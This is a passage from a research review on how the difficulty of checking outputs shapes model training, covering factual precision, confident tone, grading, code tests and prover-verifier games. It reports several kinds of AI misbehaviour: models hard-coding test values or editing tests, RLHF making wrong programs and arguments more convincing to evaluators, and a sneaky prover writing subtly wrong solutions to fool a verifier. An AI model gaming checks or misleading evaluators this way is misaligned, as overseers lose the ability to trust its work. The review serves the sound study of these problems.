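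In the first stage, the model wrote ten answers to each question and learned to imitate the one with the highest precision. Average precision rose from 45% to 56%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5, so the answers became more accurate partly by containing fewer claims. In this stage the model also learned to reason at length before answering, which might account for some of the change. When the researchers tried training on pairs of answers, they used only pairs of similar length. The more accurate answer tends to be shorter, so the model would otherwise have learned to be brief.

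In the second stage, the model wrote several answers to each question and training favoured those with the highest reward:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. The third rewards relevance and general quality, which a language model judges by comparing the answer with one from a reference model. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. The table shows averages over six sets of questions, and its last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

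| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
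| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone makes answers much shorter and less detailed, but in this experiment it raised the number of supported claims. Part of the reason may be the extra 1 in the denominator, which penalizes short answers. With it, the informative answer about Marie Curie scores 9/11, or 0.82, and the trivial one 4/5, or 0.80. The effect is small for answers with dozens of claims, but adding safe claims to a long answer that still contains errors raises its precision even without the extra 1.

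The answers instead became less relevant. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for detail encouraged more of this, and GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers only 37% of the time. A reward for relevance reversed the decline. Chen and colleagues' main model uses rewards for precision and relevance but not detail, and it still makes 23% more supported claims than the original.

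The size of λ matters because it sets how much detail counts relative to accuracy. At λ = 0.1, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07 to the reward, as much as a seven-point gain in precision. At λ = 0.01, it adds about 0.007. With the larger weight, the model made many more supported claims but also more unsupported ones, and its answers again became less useful than the original model's.

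No human checked these results, because the researchers considered it too expensive. VeriScore supplied both the counts and the reward, although the final scoring used a slower version with different models. A trivial fact counts as much as an important one, so "supported claims" is an imperfect measure of detail.

These experiments connect the effort of checking to vagueness more directly than the Anthropic papers connect it to refusal. Developers reward precision because a program can confirm claims one by one, but this check misses omissions and irrelevant material. Adding a check for relevance removed the harm to usefulness. Roit and colleagues' summaries fit the same pattern, as they also lost details in training. Another remedy is to do part of the checking work before training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question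 in advance and combines it with a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length.

### Raters' preference for confident answers

Most of the evidence suggests that raters dislike phrases like "I'm not certain", though they might be expected to welcome them if they distrusted claims they hadn't checked.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. Ordinary raters marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The raters missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than normal ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

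An attention check in the first experiment also suggests that people judge accuracy by general impression. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. Such answers were irrelevant but no less true, and the instructions told raters to judge facts independently of the question. Raters still marked these answers as less factual.

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. Better answers may sound more confident, so this doesn't show that a confident tone raises ratings. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of quality. They call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

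Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined expressions of certainty and doubt in four sets of preference data used to train an open reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore preferred plain statements to emphatic ones, and they liked expressions of doubt least.

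The reward model favored plain replies much more strongly than the preference data did. Zhou and colleagues tested it on replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with expressions of certainty 0.82, and replies with expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain replies and those expressing doubt means that the plain reply should win 99.7% of the time, whereas plain texts had an advantage of only about 9% in the preference data. The test replies were very short, so the added phrase made up much of the text, which may have exaggerated the difference. Even so, training a policy on those scores would strongly discourage hedging. Consistent with this, the models Zhou and colleagues examined expressed doubt more often than certainty before RLHF, and certainty more often than doubt afterwards.

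Raters' dislike of hedging may be partly justified. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, the models were right 32% of the time when they expressed doubt and 53% of the time when they expressed certainty. A rater who marks down hedged answers without checking them will therefore often mark down wrong ones. But because such ratings penalize the hedge rather than the error, training on them can remove the hedge and leave the answer wrong.

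The reward model for Anthropic's first assistant scored a fluent but false answer much higher than an admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues wrote both replies, to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance and suggested Google. The other explained the process fluently but said there were 270 electors in total and that 250 were needed to win, when the correct figures are 538 and 270. The researchers had told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but hadn't expected them to check many facts, and raters often chose replies containing web links that didn't work. The example is limited evidence because people wrote both replies, while the reward model had been trained only on text written by models.

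Readers lose useful information when models stop hedging. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues designed, 25 people saw the opening words of a reply and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer. When a reply expressed certainty, they relied on it about 90% of the time, and they relied on plain statements almost as often. When a reply expressed doubt, they looked up the answer about 90% of the time. So if a model stops hedging without becoming more accurate, people will trust more of its mistakes.

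### When guessing beats "I don't know"

Automatic grading can discourage stated uncertainty even when it never makes a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam that takes no marks off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. A model whose best guess has a probability p of being right can expect

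p − (1 − p)c

points from guessing. This is more than 0 when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If errors cost nothing, c is 0, and any guess with some chance of being right beats "I don't know". To make guessing worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the grader can set the penalty to

c = t/(1 − t)

since c/(1 + c) then equals t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, evidently by mistake.) They propose stating the threshold in each question, so that a model can adapt to it.

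Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing false claims. Right-or-wrong grading also discourages vagueness. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The birthday is in autumn, but "sometime in autumn" would have earned nothing from a grader looking for an exact date.

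This kind of grading is common partly because it makes answers easy to check. According to *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), most research on training models to reason rewards correct final answers because this is simple and works at large scale. But ease of checking doesn't explain why wrong answers aren't penalized, since a grader with an answer key already knows which answers are wrong and could take points off without extra checking. The incentive to guess comes from how developers choose to score answers, which they could change without spending more on raters.

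Checking cost returns when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts a share f of wrong answers as right, its false positive rate. The chance that it marks a guess as right is then p + (1 − p)f, and guessing pays when this chance is above t. That happens when

p > (t − f)/(1 − f)

If a penalty for wrong answers is meant to make models answer only when they are more than 75% confident, a grader that misses half of the errors lowers that threshold to 50%. If the grader misses three quarters of them, guessing always scores better on average than abstaining, as it would with no penalty. Kalai and colleagues note that several of the benchmarks use language models as graders, which sometimes accept wrong guesses.

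Graders can also reject right answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an exact-match program will mark a valid answer wrong if its list of accepted answers doesn't include that wording. If this happens to a tenth of right answers, a model needs to be 83% sure, instead of 75%, before guessing raises its expected score. A penalty for errors therefore sets the intended threshold only if the grading is accurate. The model still guesses too much if the grader accepts wrong answers, and it declines questions it could have answered if the grader rejects right ones.

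Current models sometimes behave as if wrong answers carried a penalty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, tended to decline questions when its confidence fell below about 39%, even without being given a threshold. By the formula above, that corresponds to a penalty of about 0.63 points for a wrong answer. The model declined more often when the prompt set a higher threshold, but it was somewhat too cautious because it gave its own confidence only about two thirds of the weight it should have had relative to that threshold. Stating the threshold can therefore change a model's behaviour without further training, but the experiment doesn't show what produced the default of 39%.

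### What depends on the cost of checking

The difficulty of checking answers is most clearly linked to vagueness and padding, because the scores that encourage them count only what a program can confirm. The link is weaker for the evasive replies of Anthropic's models, since raters would probably have called them harmless however much time they had. Training seems to discourage stated uncertainty when answers are hard to check. Raters who can't tell whether a claim is true judge it by how confident it sounds, which makes them too trusting rather than suspicious.

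None of these studies gave some raters more time or better information than others to judge the same answers. A simple experiment could show raters pairs of confident and hedged answers and give half of the raters the correct facts. If the raters with the facts chose the hedged answers more often than the other raters did, the effort of checking would be a cause of the preference for confidence, not just a plausible explanation for it.

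## Code: passing a few tests or a short review

Programs are easier to check than most factual answers because a computer can run them. Programmers rely heavily on unit tests, each of which runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test takes moments to run but covers only one case. If a program gives the wrong output for a share d of inputs, its chance of passing n randomly chosen tests is

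(1 − d)ⁿ

A program that is wrong on 20% of inputs passes two random tests 64% of the time, but it passes 34 of them only about 0.05% of the time. Running 34 tests instead of two takes almost no extra time, but writing them does, because somebody has to think of inputs that might cause trouble and work out the right outputs. Even a thorough set of tests doesn't measure whether other programmers can read and maintain the code.

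### Rewarding the two easiest tests

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a policy trains on a partial check. They used APPS, a set of algorithmic programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed all of its tests. In a pilot study, people judging such programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one, so the researchers simulated a human rater with an automatic reward of 1 if the policy's program passed the problem's two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were the ones that the starting model's programs passed most often.

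This reward matched the people's verdicts fairly well. It correlated with them at 0.59, while different people's verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63. True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49. But the training on programs used no human judgments, so the experiment tests a simulation of RLHF.

The policy was a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder already trained to imitate reference solutions. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs it wrote before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. A verdict given with full confidence earned them $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong.

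A second experiment used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The policy, a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models. The general one had learned from the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. The task-specific one had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading the whole passage would take most people about 15 minutes.

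| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

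Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't become lazier either. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (an average of 558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten made more errors when judging the trained model's programs than the starting model's, although with so few people the average increase is only just statistically significant.

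### How the programs changed

Before the training, a wrong program typically failed an evaluator's first test. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests. In one example, a program passed four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. It would have passed four tests drawn at random from APPS about 0.5% of the time. Wen and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the problem, but it shows how different people's quick tests are from a random sample. People tend to test simple cases, which the reward had also covered.

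The wrong programs also became harder to read. They had more complicated branches and loops and fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job). Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to depend on their tests, which the programs passed. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as trying to read past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues then trained a model that was rewarded only when its program passed every test. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. Evaluators also became more confident in their verdicts, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. The human evaluation for this comparison used 160 of the original 250 problems.

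The researchers varied how much of a program's behaviour the reward covered and observed the result, so this comparison is good evidence that the incomplete check caused the harm. It doesn't directly show that the effort of checking caused it, because people had already written all the tests, and the researchers chose to use two of them to imitate a hurried rater.

### The reading experiment and its missing stories

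The results for reading questions have held up less well. In 2026, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll published a reanalysis on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the supervised model that came with the code, which hadn't yet been trained on the reward, answered B in 88.5% of cases.

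The cause appeared to be the input, because the training code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that the shortened one had too little information to settle the question in 86–88% of the examples. GPT-4o picked the right answer from the full story at least 92% of the time, so its judgment is probably reliable enough.

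The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. An appendix table in Wen and colleagues confirms this for the task-specific reward model. Without the story, a reward model can learn which arguments sound right but can't check whether they are. The policy usually couldn't work out the correct answer either. Its accuracy before this training was about 52%, compared with 50% for guessing between two answers, so it could improve little except its persuasiveness.

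The original authors told Fluri and colleagues that the limits were part of the design, because shortened texts and missing information are normal in realistic human evaluation. The first author added that the human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Fluri and colleagues objected that those judges had other information for checking the arguments, and that the original paper never mentions the limits.

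The reply has some merit, since a rater with no time to open the story is in much the same position as a reward model that never receives it. But the evaluators in the experiment had the passage and could at least look up a quotation. Hiding most of the story from the policy is harder to defend, because it doesn't correspond to any limit on what raters can check. The task-specific reward model learned from the judgments of people who were told to do their best and had no time limit, so its weakness didn't come from hurried raters either.

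Fluri and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can't process such long texts, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

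To separate these changes, Fluri and colleagues kept the new model and the reasoning but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the stories. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, which suggests that the decline in the original setup also depended on the older model or the way it answered. Fluri and colleagues conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared at this point, but they define it narrowly, as reward rising while accuracy falls. That definition excludes a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same, which was the main concern of Wen and colleagues.

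The reanalysis reran only one of the three settings, partly because each run needed eight specialized graphics chips for about three days. It also had no human evaluators, so it can't show whether people would catch the remaining errors, since a model can become right more often and still become more convincing when it is wrong. The policy and the reward model got access to the stories at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better judging and how much from the policy being able to read the stories.

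Even so, the reading results no longer support a general claim about RLHF. They show what can happen when neither the policy nor its judge has the information needed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, a situation a competent developer would try to avoid.

The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. The training code truncated about a third of the prompts and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. Fluri and colleagues suspect that this limit encouraged dense code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read. They didn't retrain the programming model, so nobody knows how much difference the limits made.

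These limits are unlikely to explain the whole result. The model trained on all the tests presumably worked under the same limits, yet it became more correct and misled evaluators less. A shortened prompt may have made complete solutions rarer and so favored simple partial ones, but the choice of reward evidently mattered too. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the paper's two results for this report's question, though its exact figures may be inflated.

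### Changes that pass the tests but fail review

Competition problems have short, self-contained solutions. Most professional programming involves changing a large body of existing code. On open-source projects, a programmer submits the change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers review it before merging it into the main code. They consider whether it works and whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the project's conventions.

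METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has compared tests with this kind of review in two studies. The studies measure how much the tests miss, which is relevant to training because developers also use tests as rewards. Neither study trained a model, so they can't show the effects of training on such rewards.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own programmers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's changes passed the programmers' tests, which it never saw, in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 changes, each for a different task. Four of these had passed the tests, but the staff found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

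| Problem found in review | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting or types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The tests detected most failures of the main function. For everything else, changes that passed were about as likely to have problems as changes that failed, although four changes are far too few for a reliable comparison. Passing the tests was a sign of real progress, but it didn't mean the work was finished. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task had originally taken.

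The reviewers in this study weren't maintainers of the projects, and both projects have unusually strict standards. A larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), addressed the first problem by recruiting four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. This widely used benchmark tests whether a model's changes resolve 500 real issues from Python projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told who or what wrote each one.

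Maintainers can disagree about what good code is, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' results by this figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. This adjustment narrowed the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate from 35 percentage points to 24. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

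Some rejections were about style. Others were for more serious problems that the tests had missed, where the change broke other code or didn't fix the issue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes from it that passed the tests and failed at the main task. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

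The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments affects estimates of what AI can do. METR calculated the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by tests and about eight minutes when it was judged by maintainers. Both figures are rough because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length.

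Several features of the study probably made the models look worse than they would in practice. Each agent had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. Newer models may also do better. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which may have made the models look better, since a real reviewer might not overlook them.

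If developers train AI models on tests, the multitask models from earlier predict that pass rates will improve faster than the qualities the tests leave out. METR found that the AI models' pass rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate. But the difference is only weakly significant, and it shrinks to about four points, with a very wide margin of error, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release. The data cover five models from two companies and don't include how the companies trained them, so they are very weak evidence about the effect of training.

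Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works equally well. METR found little sign of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid solution. However, METR hadn't picked those changes at random, and people had already screened SWE-bench Verified to remove tests that were too strict.

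### Code written to fit the tests

Evidence about training itself comes from developers. In February 2025, Anthropic reported in its documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model sometimes wrote code to suit particular tests, usually by returning the value a test expected instead of calculating it. Sometimes the model edited the test to match its program's output. It tended to do this after several failed attempts at a general solution, and it often acknowledged this in a code comment.

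Anthropic attributed the behaviour to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. People trying out the model hadn't noticed it because it was rare in ordinary use, but automatic classifiers found it in training records. The company made some corrections before release. It didn't publish an experiment comparing training with and without the weak tests, so the explanation rests on its own account of what it saw.

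In an example from the documentation for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic asked its models to write a function that calculates integrals and supplied four tests, one of them deliberately wrong. That test expected 0.1526, but the correct answer was about 0.8427. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first wrote a correct solution, then added code that recognized all four test inputs and returned the expected values. Claude Opus 4 added a correction factor for the faulty test alone and told the user that the expected value seemed to be wrong. When Anthropic also asked for a general solution, with no hard-coding of the tests and a report of any incorrect ones, Claude Opus 4 left the function unchanged and reported the error, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote a special case.

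If a grader only runs the tests, a model gets credit for writing a special case to pass a faulty test but none for reporting the fault, just as an exam gives no credit for "I don't know".

Anthropic had several ways of measuring how often its models did this. One set of difficult coding problems could be solved honestly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tended to cheat on them. Anthropic judged the answers with a classifier and with hidden tests, which the models couldn't write code to fit. Another set contained only tasks that no honest solution could pass, like the one with the integral.

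| Measure | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems, according to the classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Hard problems, according to hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, plain request | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, told not to hard-code | 80% | 19% | 7% |

The newer models did better on every measure, but the rate on hard problems fell by 80–90% according to the classifier and by only about half according to the hidden tests. Hidden tests can detect code that is too narrow even when it contains no obvious special case, so part of the problem may have become less visible instead of going away. The hidden tests may also count some honest mistakes, which would leave some failures however well the model behaved.

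For the newer generation, Anthropic monitored training more closely, using improved classifiers and human reviewers who had learned to recognize this kind of cheating. It also fixed training tasks that were easy to exploit, matched the instructions for those tasks more closely to what the reward measured, and made the reward harder to cheat. Because these changes were made together, and the models also differed in other ways, the results don't show which change helped most.

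The effect of instructions is clearer because the comparison uses the same model and the same tasks. Telling the model not to hard-code reduced the rate from 51% to 19% for Claude Opus 4 and to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no real difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. (Anthropic first reported 5% for Claude Opus 4 and later corrected it to 19%.) Such an instruction takes almost no effort to write, but it only helps if the user includes it and the model has learned to follow it.

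The behaviour persisted into 2026. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems after a plain request and on 20% after a warning. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 45% and 37.5%. Anthropic may have changed the problems since 2025, so these numbers can't be compared with the ones in the table. They also overstate how often users would see the behaviour, since most real tasks can be solved without cheating.

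### Tests that are harder to satisfy

One obvious remedy for weak tests is to write better ones. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tries to capture a maintainer's whole judgment in automated checks. Lu, Pan and colleagues work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source programmers wrote 150 tasks based on projects they maintain, and set the conditions a change would have to meet before they would merge it.

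Several of the checks address weaknesses of ordinary unit tests:

- The agent has to write its own tests, and these must fail on the original, faulty code. A test that passes whatever the program does earns nothing.
- A change must stay within limits on which files it touches and how many lines it adds.
- For complicated tasks, a language model adapts the maintainer's tests to the names and wording in the agent's solution, so that a valid solution doesn't fail over a superficial difference.
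- A language model reads the change and judges qualities such as readability.

Each task's writer also had to test its checks. Acting as a lazy or dishonest programmer, the writer tried to get a wrong or incomplete solution to pass, then tried to write a valid solution that the checks would reject. Lu and colleagues, assessing their own company's product, report that the finished benchmark has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark.

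One task was to write a function that would print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the program's error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test that only compares outputs would pass. But if a programmer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer would have refused to merge the change for this reason, and a check written for this task rejects it.

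In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores are already dated because Cognition has revised the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that one revision gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up a source containing the solution, and that Cognition's public ranking has since moved to version 2.0.

FrontierCode, too, is an evaluation, so its scores don't show how training on checks like these would change a model. Finding out would be difficult because the tasks take so long to write. Each one took its maintainer more than 40 hours, so the 150 tasks took over 6,000 hours of expert work. Once written, the checks can be run repeatedly with little effort, but a training set of 10,000 such tasks would take over 400,000 hours to write. Developers who want that many will probably have to accept weaker tests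 or find a faster way to write strong ones.

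## Mathematics: training solutions to be easy to check

When a mathematics problem has an answer key, a program can check a model's final answer with very little computation and few mistakes. But the program ignores the working, which a reader without the key needs to decide whether to believe the answer. The reader's ability to confirm the answer therefore suffers, even though the check is accurate.

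### Rewarding only the final answer

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how to train models to write legible solutions in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, working at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. Legibility means how easily a given checker can tell whether a solution is correct. They first trained a model on grade-school word problems, basing the reward only on the final answer. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible.

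The researchers then showed human contractors solutions from the starting model and from two later points in training. The contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably but were slower and less accurate with solutions from later in training. Their accuracy fell furthest on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

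Part of the fall in accuracy may come from the scoring. The researchers counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the key, but they told contractors to judge the whole solution. A contractor who rejected a solution with garbled working but the right final answer was presumably marked wrong. Longer solutions take longer to read, which is enough to explain the loss of speed.

Kirchner and colleagues didn't establish why the solutions became unreadable. A clear solution and a garbled one with the same right answer earn the same reward, so by the first section's formula, training should leave the ratio between them unchanged. Garbled solutions could still spread if the habits that produce them, such as solving a problem several times, also make right answers more frequent. Real training may also drift in ways the formula leaves out.

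### Completeness and soundness

Their remedy adds a second model, a small verifier that scores solutions without seeing the key. They call the model that writes the solutions the prover. If h(x) is the prover's solution to problem x, and v is 1 when the verifier accepts a solution and 0 when it rejects it, the ideal has two parts:

- Completeness: for every problem x, h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
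- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover s of the same kind, if s(x) is incorrect, then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

A verifier that accepts everything fails on soundness, like the credulous rater in the first section. One that rejects everything is sound but fails on completeness, like an extremely distrustful rater. Soundness covers only provers of the same kind, not every wrong solution that anyone could write, because the aim is to decide whether to trust a model of a certain size, design and training.

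No neural network meets these conditions exactly, so Kirchner and colleagues measured approximate versions. They measured completeness by checking that the prover was usually right and that the verifier accepted most of its correct solutions. They measured soundness by checking that the verifier rarely accepted wrong solutions from models trained for a limited time to deceive it. In both measures, correctness depends only on the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning still counts as correct if it reaches the right number.

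### A helpful and a sneaky prover

The prover is one model with two roles, which the prompt assigns at random. In the helpful role it should solve the problem correctly, and in the sneaky role it should write a convincing solution with a wrong answer. Half of the training problems are for the verifier and half for the prover. Each round has three steps:

1. A fresh copy of the small model learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem. The solutions come from the starting prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
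2. A fresh copy of the large model trains as the prover, with a reward that combines the verifier's score and the correctness of the answer.
3. The new prover's solutions, both helpful and sneaky, join the training data for the next verifier.

To calculate the prover's reward, the software takes several solutions to one problem in one role and subtracts their average score from each score. A solution at or below the average gets −1, whatever its answer. A solution above the average gains its lead over the average if its answer suits the role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. For example, if the verifier gives four solutions an average score of 0.5, the rewards are:

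| Verifier's score | Lead over average | Final answer | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | Wrong | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Right | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | Right | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | −2.5 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a right answer that fails to convince the verifier gets no more reward than a wrong one that fails to convince it. Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving a fixed penalty to any solution whose answer didn't suit the role. This worked less well, possibly because the two roles quickly developed different styles, which can let a verifier tell right from wrong by style without learning to find errors. With the main reward, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but hardly better than chance in the last.

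### Why train a model to deceive the verifier

Without a sneaky role, the verifier learns only from mistakes the prover happens to make. The easiest way to earn a high score may then be to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version without roles, in which the reward was just the verifier's score. In each round they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, then used its solutions to train the next verifier.

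The verifiers generally became harder to fool over the rounds, so this procedure also exposed some of their weaknesses. But contractors didn't become significantly better at judging the prover's solutions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sneaky role, because this version also stopped rewarding right answers. A cleaner test would remove only the sneaky prover and keep the helpful prover's reward, but Kirchner and colleagues didn't try that.

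### Results by round

When one model was trained in both roles, the helpful prover solved more problems each round, and the sneaky prover needed more training each round to write wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Because the roles shared a model, the researchers also trained separate sneaky models to attack the verifiers, using three different rewards. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier whose initial training used 1% as much computing power as the prover's. A verifier at 0.1% remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fifth round.

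The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder to see. In the first round, one solution added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours to 150 minutes, and then subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. A fourth-round problem asked how much two people would each pay to paint 1,150 square feet, when a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution divided 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raised the number of gallons from three to four and each person's share from $75 to $100. The other steps are sound, so a reader who doesn't check that division will find nothing wrong. Another solution from the same round had a mistake that was easier to see, giving November 11 days instead of 30.

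Verifier size mattered at the extremes. Verifiers with between 0.1% and about 1.6% of the prover's computing power produced similar training patterns. At 0.01%, training became unstable and the provers were weak. One solution to a question about a father's age discussed "useful notations" and ended with a total of 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. A strong verifier may also be able to fill in missing steps, so the prover would gain little by writing them out.

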